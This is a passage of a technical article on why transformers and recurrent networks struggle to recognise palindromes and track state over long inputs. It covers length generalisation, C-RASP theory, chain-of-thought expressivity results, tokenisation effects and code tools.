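| Unmarked | The first and last letters match | 63% | Best transformer, 63% |
| Unmarked | The length is even | 77% | Average LSTM, 76% |
| Unmarked | The length is even and the three outermost pairs match | 89% | Best LSTM, 88% |
| Marked | There is exactly one # | 86% | Best transformer, 87% |
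| Marked | There is exactly one # and the length is odd | 95% | Best recurrent network and best LSTM, 95% |

The evidence that networks check for even length is strong, though a score similar to that check's would not prove it by itself. In the appendix's results for unmarked palindromes, the best accuracy on long strings was 76.3% for 12 of the 16 combinations of recurrent architecture, training objective and validation set. Networks that compared letters with varying success would not have such uniform scores. Several of the LSTMs also classified only 79% of their training strings correctly, so they seem never to have learned more than the length check.

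A finite automaton can carry out every check in the table. The last one takes five states. Checking for even length and comparing the three outermost pairs of letters takes 135, because the automaton has to remember only the first three letters, the last three, and whether the length so far is odd or even. No finite automaton can recognise palindromes, but one with 135 states would do about as well on this test as the best LSTM, so a score of 88% is not evidence that a network stored the first half of the string.

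On the marked palindrome task, a network could similarly score about 97% on strings of up to 40 symbols by checking that the # is exactly in the middle, without comparing any letters. Of the 24 networks in the appendix, 10 scored exactly 96.7% on new short strings, including transformers, recurrent networks and LSTMs. Three others scored above 99%, so they must have been comparing letters. On the long test set, those three scored 54%, 54% and 58%, which was worse than networks that had learned only the format.

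Butoi and colleagues found this kind of behaviour in other languages. On binary addition, for instance, the recurrent networks and LSTMs made mistakes only on strings with the right format and the wrong sum. In the two languages where the researchers measured this, transformers did worst on wrong strings that were only one or two edits away from a correct one. In most cases larger networks did no better.

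### More layers and blank tokens

Jerad and colleagues repeated the test on unmarked palindromes in 2026 with larger transformers and more data. Their models had about 1.2 million weights and trained on a million strings of up to 50 letters. The test strings again had up to 500 letters, and the non-palindromes were generated by Butoi and colleagues' method. In each type's best of five runs, an ordinary transformer scored 68%, one that repeated its middle layers more often on longer strings scored 67%, and one that also had blank tokens after the string scored 72%.

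All three scores are below the 77% that a check for even length would score under this recipe. The last model is the most informative because its blank tokens can attend to the whole string, which removes the handicap of causal masking. It also has more than enough layers for the hand-built method, but training still did not find that method. The extra tokens may explain the gain of four or five points, but the difference could also be luck, since each model has only one reported score, the best of five runs.

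### Unfamiliar positions

Delétang and colleagues suggest that transformers fail on longer strings because those strings contain positions that did not occur in training. In their reversal task, n letters are followed by n blanks, and the transformer has to fill the blank at position p with the letter at position 2n + 1 − p. For abb, the blanks at positions 4, 5 and 6 take the letters at positions 3, 2 and 1. Training covers positions up to 80, while the longest test goes up to position 1,000. The researchers found that the vectors after a trained transformer's first layer were similar for strings of 40 and 50 letters but completely different for strings of 150 letters.

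This is part of the explanation, since a network cannot be expected to handle inputs unlike any it trained on. Butoi and colleagues also cite Anian Ruoss and others, who later found that transformers do better on the same tasks with randomised positional encodings.

Transformers can still do well on some tasks when positions are unfamiliar. Those trained by Delétang and colleagues scored 96.4% on checking whether the first and last letters match and 91.9% on sorting, at the same new lengths. Neither task requires finding a letter at an exact position in the middle of the string. On reversal, the best score was 62.3%, even after the researchers tried four kinds of positional encoding and no encoding. Two of the four had helped language models with texts longer than those in training.

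The models of Jerad and colleagues had no positional encoding, so longer inputs could not give them unfamiliar position codes. They could still work out positions with the averaging method described earlier. The average is 0.025 at position 40 and 0.002 at position 500, so longer inputs still produce unfamiliar numbers inside the network. This matters only if the method depends on telling such numbers apart.

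### Sensitivity

Another explanation is how often changing one symbol reverses the answer. Butoi and colleagues, citing 2024 work by Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin, observe that transformers struggle with languages where this happens often, parity being the extreme case. But in the palindrome task, a 20-letter string has on average only about 0.04 positions where a change reverses the answer, as described earlier, so by this measure palindromes should be easy.

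The average sensitivity is so low because almost no 20-letter string is a palindrome, but half of the strings in these experiments are. Changing any letter of a 20-letter palindrome breaks it, so the average on a balanced test is at least 10, which is half the figure for parity. Butoi and colleagues make the same point about the language of strings 0101…01, whose sensitivity is low over all strings but high over their data set.

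Sensitivity may well make palindromes hard for transformers, but it cannot explain why they are harder than some other languages. The strings a^n b^n are just as sensitive, because changing any letter of aaabbb also breaks the pattern, yet Jerad and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which transformers succeeded on them.

### Which methods carry over to longer strings

A theory that does treat them differently uses C-RASP, a restricted relative of RASP that Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024. At each position, a C-RASP program can read the letter, count how many positions so far have a given property, compare counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". Some versions add positional functions, which let the program look a fixed number of places back or test whether a position is odd or even. But a program cannot calculate a position and then look up the letter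 there.

Counting is enough to recognize a^n b^n. The program marks every a that has a b somewhere before it, then accepts if there are no marks and the numbers of a's and b's are equal. For aabb, the counts of marks, a's and b's are 0, 2 and 2, so it accepts. For abab there is one mark, so it rejects. The program needs only these three counts for a string of any length.

RASP reverses a string by looking up position n − i or its equivalent, which C-RASP does not allow. No C-RASP program can recognise palindromes, with or without a marker. Like a counter machine, such a program has too few combinations of counts to distinguish all the possible first halves, even with access to the last few letters.

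This alone implies nothing about transformers, which can do more than C-RASP programs. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), by Huang, Yang and colleagues, makes the connection by proving that, under an idealised model of learning, transformers generalise to longer strings on every task that a C-RASP program can solve. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that this model involves a series of transformers trained on longer and longer strings, where generalisation means that they all settle on the same algorithm. Real training on strings of up to 40 letters is a single step in such a series.

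The theorem guarantees success on tasks inside C-RASP but does not prove failure outside it, and the evidence for failure comes from experiments. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that, in Huang and colleagues' tests on algorithmic problems and formal languages, transformers generalised on the problems inside C-RASP with positional functions and failed on those outside. A transformer with suitable weights could solve some of the problems on which they failed. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same pattern for regular languages. With training strings of up to 200 symbols and test strings of up to 500, accuracy stayed high for languages inside C-RASP and fell steadily with length for the others, whatever the random starting point.

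The theory also explains why transformers scored lower on palindromes than a check for even length would. Huang and colleagues show that C-RASP cannot recognise the strings of even length unless it has a positional function that distinguishes odd positions from even ones. A recurrent network can track whether the length is odd or even by switching between two states, as in parity. In a transformer without suitable positional information, even this length check does not carry over to longer strings.

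Some results fit less well. Jerad and colleagues place a^n b^n and Dyck-1 inside C-RASP and palindromes and Dyck-2 outside it. Their ordinary transformer scored 90% on a^n b^n, 85% on Dyck-1, 83% on Dyck-2 and 68% on palindromes. The two languages inside C-RASP did score higher, but Dyck-1 beat Dyck-2 by only two points. The 90% on a^n b^n is also weak evidence that the network counts. By the same kind of estimate as before, a network that checked only for some a's followed by some b's, without counting either, would score about 92%.

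The strings 0101…01 are a clearer exception. C-RASP can recognise them by counting, because every prefix has either as many 0s as 1s or one more 0, and the full string has equal numbers of each. The transformers of Butoi and colleagues averaged only 72% on this language, and the best reached 86%, while the recurrent networks and LSTMs averaged 97%. Being in C-RASP therefore does not guarantee that a language will be learned in an ordinary training run, though these transformers were trained on only 10,000 short strings, far from the conditions of the theorem.

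The recurrent networks need a different explanation, because they do not have to look up positions. They could have stored the first half of a 40-letter string, and some evidently did this well enough to score above 98% on short palindromes. But training gave no advantage to an update rule that works beyond 20 letters on each side. In Delétang and colleagues' experiment, a stack solved this problem because the same push and pop operations work at any stack height.

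## Written reasoning, code and tokens in deployed language models

The networks in those experiments had to answer as soon as they had read the string. A deployed language model can first write a chain of thought and reread it, which gives it more sequential steps than its layers alone allow and a memory that grows as it writes.

### A transcript for abba

One method is to spell the string with numbered letters, write it out backwards, and compare the two versions. In the reversed version, each entry has two numbers, its new place and the letter's old place:

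| Stage | For abba | For abab |
|---|---|---|
| Spell | 1 a, 2 b, 3 b, 4 a | 1 a, 2 b, 3 a, 4 b |
| Reverse | 1 4 a, 2 3 b, 3 2 b, 4 1 a | 1 4 b, 2 3 a, 3 2 b, 4 1 a |
| Compare | 1 same, 2 same, 3 same, 4 same | 1 different |
| Answer | yes | no |

After writing "1 4 a", the model adds one to the first number and subtracts one from the second, which gives "2 3". It then finds the 3 in the spelled version and copies the letter after it, b. Each token depends on only a few earlier ones, and the model never has to calculate a mirrored position in one step, which the trained transformers failed to do on longer strings. This method uses about seven tokens per letter.

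A shorter transcript records the moves of a pushdown automaton. Since the model has read the whole string before it starts writing, it knows the length and can switch from pushing to popping at the middle without guessing:

| Letter | Move | State | Height of the stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | push a | push | 1 |
| b | push b | push | 2 |
| b | pop b | match | 1 |
| a | pop a | match | 0 |

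The model finds the top item without writing out the stack. It looks for the latest push that brought the stack to its current height, much as the five-layer transformer finds a matching bracket by its depth. At height 2, that push was b, so the third letter has to be b.

A transcript can record a Turing machine's run in a similar way. Each token gives the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction its head moves. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain how the transformer works out which symbol the head is now reading. It adds up the past moves to get the head's position, finds the last step at which the head was there, and looks up what the machine wrote at that step. Suppose the head starts on cell 1 and moves right, right and left. It is now on cell 2, where it last was at step 2, so it reads the symbol written then.

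### How many steps are enough

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that a transformer that may write t tokens before answering can recognise anything that a Turing machine with several tapes can recognise in t steps. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate the transformer on an input of n letters using about t + log n cells of memory and about t² + n² steps, apart from logarithmic factors.

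| Tokens written | Languages the transformer can recognise |
|---|---|
| About log n | Only languages in L, the class whose machines need logarithmic memory |
| About n | All regular languages and some others, but nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the languages that a Turing machine can recognise in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps helps. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a newer result that lowers the upper bound to TC0 for softmax transformers with logarithmic precision that write this many steps. TC0 already contains everything such transformers can recognise without writing any steps.

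A transformer can recognize every regular language in a linear number of written steps, because it can write down the automaton's state after each letter. For parity on 1011, it writes odd, odd, even, odd, and each word depends only on the previous word and the next bit. Without a transcript, a fixed number of layers is probably not enough for all regular languages. Linear steps are also enough for palindromes, because a two-tape Turing machine can copy the string to its second tape, move one head back to the start, and compare the tapes with the heads moving in opposite directions, all in about 3n steps. Linear steps are probably not enough for every context-free language, since that would require parsing all of them in roughly quadratic time, and nobody knows how to do that.

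The constructions assume averaging hard attention, logarithmic precision, a slightly modified form of normalisation, and heads that cannot attend to their own position. They also need a way for attention to find an exact number. Merrill and Sabharwal turn a number q into the vector (q, 1, −q, −1), scaled to length 1. The dot product of the vectors for q and k is then

(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

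which equals 1 only if q = k. For 2 and 3 it is 0.990, but for 100 and 101 it is about 0.999999995, which a 32-bit floating-point number cannot distinguish from 1. The theorem allows for this by letting the precision grow with the input.

### When a long transcript is unavoidable

These theorems show that a transcript whose length grows linearly with the input is enough to compute parity. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that a much shorter transcript is not enough if each attention head reads only one position.

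A transformer with one head can tell whether a string of any length contains a 0, even though the answer can depend on any bit, because the head can attend to a 0 wherever it appears. The proof therefore has to show that heads cannot do the same for parity. It extends Hahn's method, which fixes some letters of the input so that the heads attend to them. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the input has a million bits, and fixing half of them leaves each vector in the network dependent on at most ten of the free bits. With four layers of eight heads, fixing another 320 bits determines the next token that the transformer writes. Fixing 320,000 bits therefore determines a transcript of 1,000 tokens, which leaves 180,000 free bits with no influence on the answer. Flipping any one of them changes the parity but not the answer, so the transformer gets some string wrong.

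Amiri and colleagues show that a transformer of this kind needs no transcript for a regular language in AC0, but for any other regular language, such as parity, the transcript must grow in proportion to the input. No regular language requires an intermediate length, such as √n tokens.

They also trained transformers on parity with strings of 1 to 500 bits. Some models learned to write the running parity after every bit, and others only after every k-th bit. Training succeeded as long as k was no more than about 3, so a string of 500 bits needed roughly 170 written parities. The theorem doesn't predict the figure 3, since it allows any fixed fraction of the input length. Replacing the parities with meaningless dots helped much less, even when there were far more dots than bits, so the benefit came mainly from what the tokens recorded rather than from the extra places to compute. Two deployed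 reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, also wrote transcripts that grew at least in proportion to the number of bits.

Palindromes are not a regular language, so this division does not cover them. The method behind it also gives no lower bound for them, for the same reason as Hahn's original proof: one mismatched pair is enough to show that a string is not a palindrome. In this setting a transformer can recognise palindromes without a transcript, because Amiri and colleagues allow a different transformer for each input length. Every position can therefore know the length, which is the information missing from the two-layer method described earlier under causal masking.

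In theory, then, a model needs written reasoning more to tell whether a string has an even number of 1s than to check whether it is a palindrome. In practice, written reasoning helps with both, because models did not learn the short method for palindromes in training.

### Universal computation and its costs

With no limit on transcript length, transformers can compute anything a Turing machine can. Until recently the proofs relied on hard attention, which real models do not use. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof for softmax attention. The proof simulates counter machines instead of Turing machines, using programs in C-RASP, the restricted language described earlier that can count but cannot look up a calculated position.

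Their first version fails on palindromes, however long the transcript. A C-RASP program has too few combinations of counts to distinguish all the possible first halves, and any new tokens it writes can only use the same counts.

Jiang and colleagues solve this with relative positional encodings, which let a head count only the tokens in a chosen relation to its own position. The program can then convert the whole string into a single number, as the two-counter machine did with its stack. They prove that transformers can learn such programs in a way that generalises to longer strings, under the same idealised model of learning as before. However, the simulation is extremely slow because the number of tokens it needs grows exponentially with the number of steps the Turing machine takes.

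Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, avoid the slowdown by letting the network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the context length. They write positions in binary, so that the right position scores far enough above the others for rounding to do no harm. By their calculation, a common 16-bit number format is accurate enough for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens.

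| Result | Attention | Tokens written for t machine steps | What has to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Averaging hard attention | About t | Precision, with log t |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | Exponential in t | Precision, in proportion to t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | About t | Mainly layers and width, with log t |

A Turing machine is also an inefficient model of ordinary programs, because its head has to travel to each cell it reads. Sorting 1,000 items takes on the order of 10,000 steps on a computer that can jump to any memory address, and up to about ten million on a Turing machine. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, show that a transcript can follow the program directly. Each instruction takes at most about w² tokens, where w is the number of bits in a memory address, or about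 w if the program does not multiply or divide. The transcript cannot be much shorter, because writing a w-bit address takes on the order of w tokens. This does not speed up palindrome checking, which a Turing machine with two tapes already does in linear time.

Real models have a maximum context length, and Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. The numbered transcript above takes about eight tokens per letter, including the input, so it would fit in that context for strings of up to about 32,000 letters.

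Summaries can extend this limit. In the scheme that Brösamle and Eckstein study, the model periodically writes a summary and continues with only that summary in its context. The context then needs room only for the memory that the computation uses, not for its whole history. But the original input disappears too, so for a palindrome the summary must contain every letter that the model has not yet compared. For abba, it could shrink from abba to bb to nothing. For a million letters, the first summary would be almost as long as the string. A model that can reopen the original file needs to remember only two positions.

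Errors also accumulate. If a model writes each token correctly with probability 99.99% and one mistake spoils the result, a 7,000-token transcript, enough for a 1,000-letter string, is completely correct about half the time. At 99.9% per token, it is correct less than one time in a thousand. Models can notice and correct some mistakes, so this calculation is too pessimistic, but it explains why a method that is right in principle can fail on long inputs.

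Brösamle and Eckstein tested the effect of long contexts by training small transformers to imitate a step-by-step search for solutions to Sudoku puzzles. Models that wrote summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept the full transcript failed once it passed a certain length. Larger models handled long transcripts better, but doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference, which fits a theory in which the network has to grow with the context. The researchers stress that their theorems concern what a network can compute, and that transformers remain hard to train even on some finite automata.

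### Letters hidden inside tokens

So far each letter has been one token. In a deployed model, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note, a token is often several characters long. The model receives one vector for the whole token, not one for each letter.

Suppose that a vocabulary contains a, b and abb, and that the software always takes the longest piece that fits. The palindrome abbabba then becomes three tokens:

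abb | abb | a

The string abbabba is a palindrome, but its token sequence (abb, abb, a) is not. The first letter has to match the third token, the second and third letters have to match the end of the second token, and the middle letter is the first letter of the second token. Reversing the order of the tokens gives a, abb, abb, which spells aabbabb and not the reversed string.

The model can get round this only if it has learned how each token is spelled. The spellings form a finite table, which a model can learn from text where words and their spellings appear together. Tokens also make positions harder to calculate. The last letter of abbabba is the seventh letter but the third token. To find a letter's position, a model has to add up the lengths of all the tokens before it, and the two-layer construction for palindromes has no step for this. Similarly, to count the b's in abbabba, the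 model has to use the fact that abb contains two b's and then add 2, 2 and 0.

Spelling the string out first, as in the transcript for abba, removes most of the difficulty. Separated letters normally become separate tokens, so the later stages can work letter by letter. Any spelling mistake carries through to the answer.

### Running code

A model that can run code does not have to do the comparison itself. In Python, one expression is enough:

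`s == s[::-1]`

Here `s[::-1]` is the string s read backwards. The expression is the same whatever the string's length, and the interpreter, not the model, stores the string. The interpreter also works with characters, so tokenisation no longer affects the comparison.

If the string is part of the conversation, the model still has to copy it into the program. Copying is easier than reversing, since the model can repeat the tokens in order without working out their spelling, but a long string still takes many tokens. Changing any letter of a palindrome except the middle one breaks it, while changing one letter of a non-palindrome almost never creates a palindrome. Copying errors will therefore mostly cause the program to reject strings that it should accept.

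If the string is in a file, the model only has to write the file's name in its program, and the length of the context window no longer limits the length of the string. Small errors in the program can still produce a wrong answer. Text files usually end with an invisible line break, so a file containing abba will fail the test unless the program removes the line break first. For a phrase such as "Was it a car or a cat I saw", the program also has to remove the spaces and ignore capitalization.

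With a code tool, the system as a whole is an ordinary computer running a general method, like the laptop discussed earlier. Whether it gives the right answer depends on whether the model writes a correct program, runs it and reports the result, and has little to do with the limits of attention or of a fixed number of layers.

### Keeping track of changes over long inputs

A transcript or a recurrent state is most useful for tasks in which each step depends on the one before, which researchers call state tracking. *StateBench* (2026), an announcement by the Allen Institute for AI, gives the example of a mystery novel in which John hands Mary a knife just before a murder, and the reader has to notice that Mary now has it.

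The accompanying paper, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), sorts such problems into four levels, using a classification of finite automata by the kinds of update they need:

| Level | What can happen to a variable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | It gets a value once and keeps it | x = 4 |
| Aperiodic | A new value replaces the old one | x = 4, later x = 2 |
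| Soluble | Its new value depends on its old one | x = x + 5, with remainders |
| General | It can swap values with another variable | x, y = y, x |

Parity belongs to the soluble level, and the five-object shell game described earlier belongs to the general level. Each test problem has between 2 and 16 variables and up to 64,000 assignments, and the model must give the final values. All four levels are regular languages, because the number of variables and the number of possible values are fixed. Sixteen variables with a hundred possible values each would take only 107 bits to store. StateBench therefore tests something different from palindrome recognition, which requires memory for every letter of the first half but no long chain of updates.

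The researchers trained models with 275 million weights on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on up to 64,000. Transformers learned the first two levels at the training lengths but did not fully generalize to longer sequences. With one common kind of positional encoding, they generalized to about ten times the training length. They did not master the general level at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet, a type of recurrent network, was perfect on the first three levels at every length. It was also perfect on the general level at the training lengths, and the version that allows negative multipliers generalized to about ten times that length.

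The version without negative multipliers did better on the soluble level than earlier theory suggested, and the researchers found a way in which rounding could make this possible. Suppose the network stores the pair (9, 8), and each 1 in the input replaces the pair (x, y) with

((16x + 12y)/25, (12x + 9y)/25)

With exact arithmetic, the pair would move to (9.6, 7.2) and stay there. If the network rounds each product to a whole number after dividing by 25, (9, 8) becomes (10, 7), and the next 1 turns (10, 7) back into (9, 8). The network can therefore use the two pairs to track whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. This proves that suitable weights exist, though the trained networks may have used another method.

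The paper also tests four commercial models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All did well on the two easier levels, but on the soluble and general levels they fell to chance once inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

Architecture alone does not explain this. The researchers prove that transformers with averaging hard attention and logarithmic precision can solve every problem on the soluble level without a transcript, and a transcript of linear length is enough for all four levels. The division that Amiri and colleagues found may be relevant, since the regular languages outside AC0 are exactly the ones that the two easier levels cannot express. Under their assumptions, the transcript for these problems must grow in proportion to the number of assignments. A model that makes 10,000 updates, with a 99.99% chance of getting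 each one right, would finish without a mistake only 37% of the time. It is unclear from the scores whether the models wrote too little or made too many mistakes. The paper reports no results with code tools. One of its six problem formats is a list of assignments that is close to a working program, so a model with an interpreter could probably just run it.

The smaller open models did much better when the updates were hidden among ordinary sentences as "magic numbers", a familiar style of test, than when the same updates described spreadsheet cells. A low score on one format is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot track state.

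Studies of language models' internals also suggest that the models do not naturally work like automata. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reports that the models it examines do not update a description of the world as they read, but gather the relevant facts at the last token, when they have to answer. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) cites related findings that accuracy drifts towards chance as the number of changes grows. Looking up facts at the end works well when only the latest assignment matters, but badly when the answer depends on every change.

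### Passing on a vector instead of a token

In a standard transformer, the finished result of one pass reaches the next pass only as the token that the model has written, a restriction that *T^2MLR* (2026) and other recent designs try to remove. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, that is at most 15 bits per step. (Later positions can also attend to earlier ones, but only to vectors from below the top layer.)

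A recurrent transformer also passes on the top-layer vector. In *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026), Huang, He and colleagues from Microsoft and the University of Wisconsin–Madison feed this vector into the computation for the next token. They also add a "thought token" after each ordinary one, an extra pass through the same layers that produces no text. In principle, such a network could track parity by updating a vector at each bit without writing anything down. Li and colleagues prove that passing on vectors also helps with general algorithms. Their transformers must grow wider with the input if they write ordinary tokens, but a fixed width is enough if they pass on vectors or include a recurrent layer.

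Huang and colleagues compare adding one thought token with doubling the number of layers. In models of 16 and 20 layers, the thought token gave 83% and 95% of the improvement in text prediction that doubling gave, with about 48% fewer weights. Most of the advantage over an earlier thought-token design disappeared when they cut the link that carries the vector from one ordinary token to the next.

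They measure only how well the models predict text, and say that effects on reasoning remain to be established. Their training method also gives reason for caution about long chains of updates. Exact recurrence would force training to process tokens one at a time, so they approximate it with one to four passes over the whole text, each using the vectors from the pass before. During training, a vector can therefore influence only a few later steps through the recurrent link, while tracking parity over 500 bits would take 500 steps. A model trained with up to two thought tokens also predicted text worse with three, and worse still with four.
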